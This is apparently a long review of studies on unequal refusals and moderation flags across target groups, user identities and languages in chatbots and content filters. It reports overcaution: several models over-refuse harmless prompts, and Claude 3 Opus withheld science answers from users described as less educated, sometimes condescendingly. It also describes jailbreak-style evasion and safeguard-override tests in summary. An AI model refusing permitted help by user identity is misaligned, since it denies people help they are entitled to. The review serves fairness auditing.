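Many of these effects may be noise. Testing 88 pairings of different groups on five models gave 440 comparisons. Of these, 36 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 22 expected by chance alone.

Grok 4 had much smaller gaps than the other models. Of the pairs in the table, only the gap between Black and White people exceeded 10 points, at 25. Kim and colleagues included Grok as a model trained with fewer restrictions. Its smaller gaps don't show that it protects everyone better, because a model that writes nearly every joke it is asked for would also have small gaps. Whether a model should be equally strict in both directions is a separate question about fairness.

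### When each group has its own texts

MiJaBench shows wide gaps between target groups under much heavier attack. Its first version, from January 2026, covered 12 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found gaps of up to 33 points within a single model. The current version covers 14 models, including proprietary ones, and found a largest gap of 42 points.

The January version gives the most detail by group. In the largest model of each family, the share of safe responses was at least 15 points above the model's average when requests targeted Black people, and 9 to 12 points below it when they targeted people with mental disabilities. Models also had a high share of safe responses to requests targeting Mexicans and a low share to those targeting Chinese people.

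Brito and colleagues also ran the test in Portuguese, using hateful sentences originally written in Portuguese because an insult can lose its meaning in translation. The table compares the seven categories they report in both languages. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from the average share of safe responses in that language.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
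| Black people | +10.7 | +3.7 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.4 | +3.0 |
| Muslims | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Jewish people | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| Native peoples | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Women | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Disabled people | −6.5 | −3.4 |

In Portuguese, the order is nearly the same, with Black people at the top and disabled people at the bottom, but the gap between them shrinks from about 17 points to 7. Models also protect elderly people poorly in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy comes from how the models understand the groups, not from particular English words.

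The similar order supports them, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The Portuguese sentences come from a different collection, and "native peoples" refers to Indigenous Americans in one set and Indigenous Brazilians in the other. The averages also cover different sets of groups. The models may treat groups more evenly in Portuguese, or the Portuguese texts may differ less from group to group.

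The English results have a similar problem. Brito and colleagues attribute differences between groups solely to the models' safety training, because every group faces the same evasion techniques. But the sentences differ too, and those about some groups may be milder or less obviously harmful. A model could then comply more often with requests targeting those groups even if its safety training covered every group equally.

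The paper presents two requests to Llama-3.3-70B as evidence that the model protects Mexicans but not Chinese people. Both involve an invented game or footrace and use the same evasion technique. The model refused a request for a policy that would restrict where Mexicans may live, partly on genetic grounds. It fulfilled a request for a rule that would handicap Chinese runners in an imaginary relay. Both requests are prejudiced, but the first is plainly more extreme, so a model with no preference between the two groups might have given the same answers.

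Brito and colleagues note in their limitations section that the source texts come from collections with different labelling schemes, but they discuss this only as a problem for comparing the two languages, not for comparing groups. They resampled their prompts 1,000 times and found that each group's figure was uncertain by no more than 2.5 points. This shows that the results would change little with another draw from the same collections, but it can't show whether those collections contain harsher texts about some groups than others.

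*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers, using 421 templates filled in identically for seven groups. On the original test set, models had appeared to flag harmless text about some groups more often than others. Most of that difference disappeared once the sentences matched, because the original set included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. One gap persisted even when the models received a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Matching MiJaBench's texts across groups might likewise shrink some gaps and leave others.

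Khorramrouz and Levy needed fixed templates that would work for any group, so they chose short, generic requests and left out those with details specific to particular communities. Much real abuse depends on such details, including old libels, coded phrases and stereotypes that make no sense when applied to anyone else. A model might refuse every request for a generic insult about Jews and still comply with one for an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Templates also don't guarantee equal severity, since the same accusation can be dangerous for one group and absurd for another. Khorramrouz and Levy acknowledge that they did not measure severity.

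Fixed templates are better for showing that a model reacts to the name of the group, while texts written about each group are better for estimating how much protection that group has against the abuse it actually faces, provided the texts are realistic. An auditor who wants to do both could run the same models on both kinds of request.

### Are disabled people well or badly protected?

Kim and colleagues' joke study and MiJaBench seem to contradict each other about disability. In the joke study, four of the five models refused an able-bodied person's jokes about physically disabled people more often than the reverse, by 47.5 to 63.8 points. In MiJaBench, disabled people are the least protected category in both languages.

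Both findings can be true because Kim and colleagues compare disabled people with able-bodied people, while Brito and colleagues compare them with other minorities. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests that target Black people, 70% of those that target disabled people and 20% of those that target able-bodied people. Its refusal rate for disabled people is then 50 points higher than for able-bodied people and 20 points lower than for Black people.

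The requests also differ in how obvious the hostility is. Kim and colleagues' templates name the target openly and say whether the joke should be cruel or gentle, so a model can recognize the problem from a few words. MiJaBench hides the same kind of hostility inside a long scenario. Protection that relies on obvious signals could therefore work on the joke templates and fail on MiJaBench. The studies also cover different groups. The joke study includes physically disabled, blind and deaf people but has no category for mental disability, where MiJaBench found some of its worst results.

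Al Hasan and Biswas also concluded that models protect disabled people poorly, but this is not independent support for MiJaBench, because the English half of MiJaBench takes its hateful sentences from ToxiGen, which they also used. If ToxiGen's sentences about disability are unusually subtle, for example, both studies could find the same weakness for that reason.

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures give their conclusion little support. Airavata produced harmful content for 8.99% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model. But Airavata is the only one of the 22 models in their table for which mental disability is clearly the worst category. In one other model, Qwen-2-7B, mental disability ties for worst with three other groups at 0.03%. Physical disability is not the worst category for any model. Across the models other than Airavata, the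 average rate is 0.36% for mental disability and 0.47% for women.

The example used to illustrate the problem, a DeepSeek model's insulting description of mentally ill people, is unrepresentative. Of the 13 groups tested, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied least often with harmful requests targeting people with mental disabilities (0.05%) and most often with those targeting Jewish people (0.59%).

The Portuguese half of MiJaBench is somewhat better evidence, since its sentences come from a separate collection, ToxSyn. Models protected disabled people least there too. But members of the same team created ToxSyn, and its text is also machine-written, so a study with matched requests from a different source would add stronger evidence. The evidence that models protect disabled people less well than other minorities comes mainly from one benchmark.

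### Large gaps and small rates

A large relative gap between groups can involve few harmful responses. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content for 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, a fivefold difference but a gap of 0.16 percentage points. If about half of each group's prompts were hateful, as in ToxiGen as a whole, the model gave roughly 19 harmful responses for women and four for Muslims, out of nearly 10,000 hateful prompts about each group.

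Chance alone would probably not produce differences this large across the 13 groups, so the model may well treat them slightly differently, though this would hardly matter to someone using it in an ordinary setting. The choice of judge matters more. Llama-3.1-8B's overall harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with the first judge model and 1.12% with the second, a difference six times as large as the widest gap between groups.

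The same model showed much larger gaps in over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 11.52% of those about Latinos and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Its harmful compliance rate for Jewish people, 0.19%, was still the second highest of the 13 groups, so the extra refusals brought no visible benefit. An audit that measured only harmful compliance would have missed this more common form of unequal treatment.

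By contrast, about 80% of the attacks in the January version of MiJaBench succeeded. Qwen3-32B gave a safe response to 31% of the prompts about Black people, 9% of those about physically disabled people and 7% of those about people with mental disabilities. The rate for Black people was more than four times the rate for people with mental disabilities, but the model still produced hateful content about Black people in 69% of cases. It would be misleading to call them "protected" when they are only less exposed than the other groups.

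The two studies both used sentences from ToxiGen but got very different results. Most of the models Al Hasan and Biswas tested produced harmful content less than 1% of the time when given the raw sentences. Brito and colleagues built ToxiGen sentences into disguised requests, and most of their attempts succeeded, though they tested a partly different set of models. The disguise partly explains the difference. In English, models responded safely to about 36% of prompts using the least effective of the four evasion techniques, but only about 4% of prompts using the most effective.

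Another reason is that many ToxiGen entries are statements rather than requests. A model can respond safely to a hostile statement by disagreeing with it, while MiJaBench prompts ask the model to write hateful text.

Al Hasan and Biswas's rates are closer to what happens when someone types a prejudiced remark, and MiJaBench's are closer to what a determined attacker can achieve. Neither estimates how often ordinary users obtain hateful content. A group's apparent disadvantage may also grow or shrink with the difficulty of the test, even if the model stays the same. Refusal rates can differ only slightly between groups when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing, and the gaps can be widest in between.

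### How well the results apply to newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Khorramrouz and Levy's paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 from 2025. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open-weight models, some as old as Llama 2, from 2023. Developers have changed their training repeatedly since then, so current models may not have the same gaps. People can still download and run the older open-weight models, though, so results for those remain relevant.

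Studies of more recent models seldom break refusals down by target group. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, and 59.7% to 98.4% of those in several sets of harmful prompts. The XSTest result suggests that over-refusal is low on older tests, which leaves less room for gaps between groups. But some newer sets of harmless prompts still had refusal rates of 15% to 45%, and none of these figures measures differences between groups.

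*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) comes closer in method. It asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to justify abusive behaviour, and systematically varied the relationship between perpetrator and victim. Claude wrote a justification without any ethical caveat in 11 cases, all of which involved tracking or monitoring the victim. The experiment did not vary the victim's gender, age or ethnicity, but a similar one could.

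The most recent evidence on named groups concerns images. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini to transform pictures of people to match a given identity. The models refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones. The result for sexual orientation resembles those from text. The result for ethnicity differs from MiJaBench, in which Black people had the best protection. However, a request to change someone's apparent ethnicity isn't necessarily harmful, so some of these refusals may be over-refusals.

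That study also sent each request five times. Gemini usually gave the same answer each time, while GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Adding repeated trials to the template studies would be useful.

Newer products also rely more visibly on separate filters. In the tests of Claude Opus 5, a classifier in front of the model stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts and the model refused another 790, so the classifier accounted for about half of the refusals. A study that tests a model without its filters would miss any gaps that those filters add or remove.

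## Audits of the moderation filters around chatbots

Many companies offer moderation filters as stand-alone services, so researchers can test them on millions of sentences without going through a chatbot. Audits since 2023 have found that many filters treat the same sentence differently when the group named in it changes. Some miss abuse of particular groups, and others flag harmless writing about them. Results also differ between filters, so a group's protection depends partly on which filter a product uses.

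### How a score becomes a block

A filter typically gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, such as hate or violence. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in that category. The filter, or the developer using it, then stops text that scores above a threshold. Suppose the same insult scores 0.62 when it names one group and 0.44 when it names another. A threshold of 0.5 would stop only the first version, and lowering it to 0.4 would stop both but also block more text that is harmless.

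The developer decides what happens to a flagged text. A website can delete it automatically, send it to a human moderator or have people check only the borderline cases, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues explain in *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example of applying one threshold to two groups. The example is about classifiers in general, but its figures would mean the following for a moderation filter.

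| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts missed | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |

With the shared threshold, the filter misses more than half of the abuse aimed at group B. A lower threshold for group B brings both error rates close to group A's, but at a cost, which follows from a formula that Chouldechova published in 2017:

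*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *M*)

Here *F* is the share of harmless texts flagged, *M* the share of harmful texts missed, *p* the share of all texts that are harmful, and *V* the share of flagged texts that are harmful. At the shared threshold, *V* is 73.1% for group A and 68.5% for group B, so a flagged text is about equally likely to be harmful in either group. The formula implies that about 50% of texts about group A and 30% of texts about group B are harmful. With the lower threshold, group B's *V* falls to about 54%, so nearly half of the flagged texts about group B would be harmless.

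*F*, *M* and *V* cannot all be equal across the two groups unless *p* is the same for both or the filter makes no mistakes, so somebody has to decide which error matters most.

### OpenAI's early filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation filter. Early versions classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. The filter also reacted to "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful.

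To address the bias, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, built from templates that attached an insult such as "selfish" to a subject. An example counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group and harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The filter therefore had to learn that neither an insult nor a group's name alone makes a text hateful. On a measure of hate detection where 1 is perfect, the filter improved from 0.417 to 0.551. Some bias remained, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

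*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) tested OpenAI's filter in January 2023, combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 templates to make the same 6,764 sentences about each group. The filter's average hate score was clearly higher for sentences about women than for those about men. Disabled, Black and gay people had some of the highest averages, while Republicans and wealthy people had the lowest.

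Rozado concluded that the filter tended to protect groups that the political left considers disadvantaged, but this interpretation is politically disputed. Elderly people, poor people and people with little education also had fairly low scores, which doesn't fit that pattern. The difference between women and men accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores for those two groups. Average scores also don't show how many sentences crossed the threshold.

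The low scores for elderly and poor people may partly reflect OpenAI's definition of hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste, but not age or class. Hateful content about other groups falls under harassment, a separate category. If the 2023 filter followed a similar list, a test of its hate score alone would make elderly and poor people look less protected, however well the filter was trained.

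### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger test on seven systems. Two were dedicated filters from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and one was Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The other four were general language models prompted to rate hate speech. The test used about 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups. Most combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, and many added a call to exclude or harm the group. The rest were positive or neutral.

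The systems agreed most about hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender, which also had the highest average scores (0.77 to 0.82). They agreed least about groups defined by education, class or interests, such as animal rights activists. The table shows average scores for the same hateful sentences aimed at Christians and at "woke people". The dash marks a figure missing from Fasching and Lelkes's main text.

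| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's filter | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's filter | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 |
| Mistral Large | – | 0.739 |

OpenAI's filter has by far the largest difference between the two groups. Some of this difference may be intended, because OpenAI's list of protected characteristics includes religion but not political ideology.

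Scores from different systems are also hard to compare, because each system has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of flags that the threshold was about 0.40 for OpenAI's filter and 0.629 for Mistral's, so only OpenAI's would flag a score of 0.5. Both filters used the same threshold for every group, but Fasching and Lelkes point out that this does not make them even-handed if the scores are biased. In the general language models, the threshold varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians.

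Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's filter and Perspective averaged about 0.1, partly because the names of certain groups raised their scores. Mistral's filter gave praise of white nationalists a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. In the study, the high score counts as a false alarm, though many people would consider such praise hateful.

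The study measures disagreement between the systems, so it cannot show which one is right. Fasching and Lelkes have since begun comparing the systems' scores with human judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Newer models and hatred of women

Wang and Song tested hate-speech classifiers in September 2026. When they used matched templates, the gap that remained was in detecting hate against women. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash, and there was no clear gap for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Rozado found women better protected than men, but Wang and Song compared women with groups such as Muslims and Black people, so the two findings are compatible.

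The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4 missed statements about women in 30 templates. In 22 of them, its explanation was that the statement expressed personal dislike or did not target a group, yet it cited group hatred when the same template named another group.

When Wang and Song gave the models a definition of hate speech, the gaps for women shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition listed sex but not immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. A developer who adds a list of protected groups to a filter's prompt could therefore weaken protection for any group not listed.

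### Tests on ordinary text

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) ran real online comments rather than matched sentences through filters from OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai. They measured how much the share of flagged comments differed between groups. OpenAI's filter had the largest differences and Google Cloud's the smallest. All four filters had their largest differences for sexual orientation.

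However, a filter that treats groups evenly can still be inaccurate. Hartmann and colleagues checked whether the flags were correct and rated Google's service among the least consistent across groups. In one test, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 for every filter and found that raising it to 0.7 could make a filter's treatment of groups either more even or less even.

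Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on eight groups and found that all five were poor at detecting hate expressed without slurs or open insults. On ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written sentences used for much of MiJaBench, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

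Most of the services often missed implicit hate about disabled people, both in ToxiGen and in a separate collection of real posts. These results come from different text than MiJaBench's and support its finding of weak protection, though they concern filters rather than models' own refusals. Rozado found that open insults about disabled people received some of the highest scores, so the weakness may be limited to subtler hostility.

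*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited three guardrails, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and four pretraining filters, which remove text before a model learns from it. Errors in pretraining filters therefore affect what the model learns about a group. The table shows what share of the sentences mentioning each group the guardrails flagged.

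| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

A pretraining filter based on a list of sexual words showed the same pattern, flagging 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. A filter based on a list of slurs flagged cisgender mentions more often, at 5.7% compared with 3.5% for transgender ones.

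These rates are high partly because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. The sentences also came from ordinary web pages and were not matched across groups, so those about women may have been more sexual than those about men. A similar difference in content probably explains the most extreme result, in which Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, since 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from the sexual word list.

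Two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure does not estimate how often guardrails are wrong in normal use.

### Harmless stories that filters flag

A filter that wrongly flags stories about a group can stop a chatbot from writing about that group at all. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on film and television plots and on examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They treated a plot as harmless if its film or programme was rated PG-13, the television equivalent, or milder.

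The researchers divided the share of a group's harmless texts that a system flags by the share of all harmless texts that it flags. A value of 2 means that the system wrongly flags the group's texts at twice the overall rate. For systems that return scores, they compared median scores instead. The table shows the worst-affected of nine identity groups for each system.

| System | Worst-affected group | Ratio |
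|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flags | Men | 5.05 |
| Google Cloud, scores | Non-Christian religions | 3.58 |
| Claude, flags | Men | 2.96 |
| Llama Guard, flags | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| OpenAI, scores | Women | 1.88 |
| Perspective, scores | Men | 1.22 |

Claude, used as a filter with a moderation prompt from Anthropic, flagged about 25% of the harmless texts about men. OpenAI's filter flagged roughly 15% of them, but the ratio of that rate to its rate for all harmless texts, about 3%, was higher than Claude's. About half of the texts about men came from OpenAI's dataset rather than from plots, so it is unclear how far these results apply to stories.

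When the systems flagged text, they tended to associate disability with self-harm, both gay and straight identities with sexual content, and non-Christian religions with hate. Google's high ratio for non-Christian religions is partly an artefact, because its service also scores texts for neutral topics such as "Religion & Belief".

Proebsting and colleagues also reviewed 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per system and found violence was the most common theme for most systems. Some of these flags may be correct under the filter's own rules. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, including a shooting in a family film. A developer of a storytelling app could ignore that category or raise its threshold.

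In a separate test with short templates, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged almost nothing for seven of the nine groups, but it flagged harmless phrases about LGBT people at 3.59 times the overall rate and those about straight people at 1.83 times. OpenAI's earlier patch, which trained the filter on templates, may have worked for most identities but not for sexual orientation.

### Beyond the filter

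Filter audits can detect differences in scores that a test of refusals would miss. If an insult's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the targeted group changes, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks both versions, but the second is much closer to getting through. Auditors can also collect these scores on a large scale, as Hartmann and colleagues did with about five million queries.

The scores don't show what a chatbot would do, because the model may refuse a request that the filter passes. Also, most of the test texts are statements, while chatbot users make requests. A polite request for a cruel joke may contain nothing hateful, so a filter might have nothing to catch until the model has written the joke.

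OpenAI's filter accepts images, but OpenAI says the filter's hate category applies only to text. An audit of its hate scores therefore cannot show how well a product blocks hateful images of different groups.

Long conversations are even harder to audit with single sentences or short comments. Abuse can build up over many messages that would each score below the filter's threshold. Whether the filter catches it then depends on how much of the conversation the developer sends for checking.

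## Experiments that vary who is asking and in what language

Researchers have also changed who makes a request, its language or the country it concerns, while keeping the rest the same. One model refused harmless questions more often when the user seemed poorly educated, and models often handle harmful requests worse in languages other than English. Many of the other reported gaps are less certain, because they depend on how the researchers described the user or what they counted as a refusal.

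### Invented users

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, ran an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT write five short biographies for each identity group, such as women, Asian Americans or people aged 13 to 17. Each conversation opened with one of these biographies, followed by a request for either a political argument or dangerous or illegal information. GPT-4o judged whether each of more than 225,000 responses was a refusal, counting a polite change of subject as one.

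GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests for political arguments the user would probably dislike. It refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% of the time for liberal users. For left-leaning requests, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. When users wanted dangerous or illegal information, it refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It refused the oldest users least often.

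Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 inferred a user's politics from other details. For each invented user, they recorded the refusal rate for every request, then compared this pattern with the average patterns for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

score = ρ(user, conservatives) − ρ(user, liberals)

Here ρ is the correlation between two patterns of refusal, and a group's score is the average for its members. A higher score means that GPT-3.5 treated the group more like conservatives. Scores rose with age. Of the four ethnic groups, White users had the highest score and Black users had the lowest. Fans of American football teams with more Republican supporters also had higher scores (a correlation of 0.42 across teams).

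The results for requests for dangerous or illegal information are weaker than those for political requests. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies written for the same ethnic group, refusals differed significantly between the sets for these requests but not for political ones. A significant difference between women and men in refusals of dangerous or illegal requests could therefore come from other details in the ten biographies.

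All the gaps are probably also larger than they would be for ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not others. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Harmless questions from less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. A model should answer these questions for anyone. Each question came after a short biography of the user.

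Claude declined almost 11% of the questions when the biography described the user as a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. GPT-4 declined 0.03% for these users and 0.19% without a biography, and Llama declined 1.83% and 1.95%, respectively.

Claude could have given many of the answers it withheld, since it gave them to other users. In one refusal, it called the terminology too technical for someone with the user's experience of life in a small village. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

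Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies, most of them machine-written, may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But chatbots with a memory feature can carry personal details from one conversation to the next, so a model may have information about a user's background even when the user doesn't repeat it.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a subtler cue, the user's first name. They replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if users with different names had sent them, comparing male with female names, and White with Black, Asian and Hispanic names, across six models. Response quality did not differ significantly between groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that differences reflecting a harmful stereotype appeared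 in around 0.1% of cases.

That summary gives no refusal rates, so we can't tell whether its results agree with those of the studies that used biographies. A first name is also a much weaker signal than a paragraph about someone's schooling, and many people never share their name.

The study does show that such effects can depend on small changes in wording. One message asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT chose each meaning at different rates for Ashley and Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". An auditor who tested only one of these wordings could have reported either a large gap or none.

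### Stated identity and dialect

People more often reveal their background through how they write than by stating it. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English.

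Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to give a usable answer 1,743 times, and Haq and Saldías counted all of these as refusals, but only 38 were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The table shows the evasions for each version, out of about 2,200 prompts each.

| Version of the prompt | Evasions |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
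| User says he is White or Singaporean | 848 across the two versions |
| African American English | 116 |
| Standard English, no identity | 95 |
| Singlish | 16 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, the researchers estimated that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. They concluded that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that using dialect gets around them, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

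The figures don't support that description for African American English. Gemma evaded only slightly more often in that dialect than in standard English when the prompt stated no identity. It evaded much more often when users stated an identity, including when they said they were White or Singaporean. An unfinished sentence may simply have been harder for Gemma to interpret after a personal introduction. It is still troubling that Gemma evaded most often with users who said they were Black, because they had to ask again for help that others received at once.

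Singlish reduced evasions, but the researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they wrote with a language model's help. Another sentence in the same dialect might have had a different effect. The requests were also not harmful, so the experiment does not show that dialect makes a model more willing to help with abuse.

The way models are trained is another reason to test dialects. Haq and Saldías cite research in which filters disproportionately removed African American English from training data and reward models tended to score it lower. Those lower scores could affect what a model learns to refuse. A convincing test would use many requests, both harmful and harmless, written by native speakers.

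### Which differences are deliberate?

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 8% to 10% of them in each of three runs, and no other model refused. Llama refused more often when the person was young, less educated, religious or not White. It refused at least once for 8.1% of the White people and 75.0% of those whose race was listed as "Other".

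The stated reason for some of these refusals was that a minor was involved. A developer may well want a model to be careful when a sensitive medical question involves a child. That would not justify refusing an adult because of race or schooling, but age may be correlated with these characteristics. If the people listed as "Other" were younger on average, for example, caution about minors could account for part of the racial gap. Comparing only adults would help separate the effect of this caution from differences by race or schooling.

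The invented people were also characters for the model to play rather than users asking for help. A model might refuse to speak as a 16-year-old but still answer a 16-year-old's question.

A deliberate difference in refusals between groups should appear in the developer's policy and be limited to the subjects that the policy covers. OpenAI's separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 might justify a more cautious answer to a teenager who asks about drugs, but would hardly justify refusing to explain photosynthesis. An auditor can therefore test both kinds of question, keeping the wording the same and varying the user's stated age. If the model also refuses the photosynthesis question more often for teenagers, it has probably learned to be cautious about more subjects than the policy requires.

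Even with a policy to compare against, the cause of a difference in refusals can be unclear. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave minors the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and instead changed the subject or gently redirected them. OpenAI may have trained the model to be gentler with children, or the behavior may have come from its training data. The teen principles cannot be the reason, since OpenAI announced them later.

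Many bias tests would miss all these differences. As *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out, tests that score the content of answers usually discard refusals first. A model could refuse one group far more often and still pass if the answers it did give were unbiased.

### Harmful requests in other languages

In 2023, researchers reported that safeguards were weaker in languages with little text on the web. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, still warned in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in these languages. The 44-point gap that Aziz and colleagues found fits this warning.

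Government bodies have found smaller gaps. AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

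The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within roughly 10% to 15% of it. Protection was weakest against attempts to override safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili), only about half of responses to these attempts were acceptable for at least one model, so protection can be weak even in languages with plenty of text. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other.

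Vij and colleagues ran the test only once in most languages, and both models date from 2024. More importantly, none of the five categories was hateful content, so the test can't show whether Telugu speakers, for example, are less protected than English speakers from abuse in their own language.

Newer models may be more consistent. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and reported minimal differences in how it handled harmful requests. All seven are major languages, though, so the result is little help in predicting how the model would respond in Khmer or Yoruba.

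### Evasive answers in Zulu and refusals in German

A much larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, appeared at a security conference in February 2026. They collected more than 700,000 responses from 15 models in 13 languages, using 1,118 questions and statements about politics (about half of the total), religion, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive topics. They separated "hard moderation", an outright refusal, from "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, long disclaimers and misleading information.

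| Language | Hard | Soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

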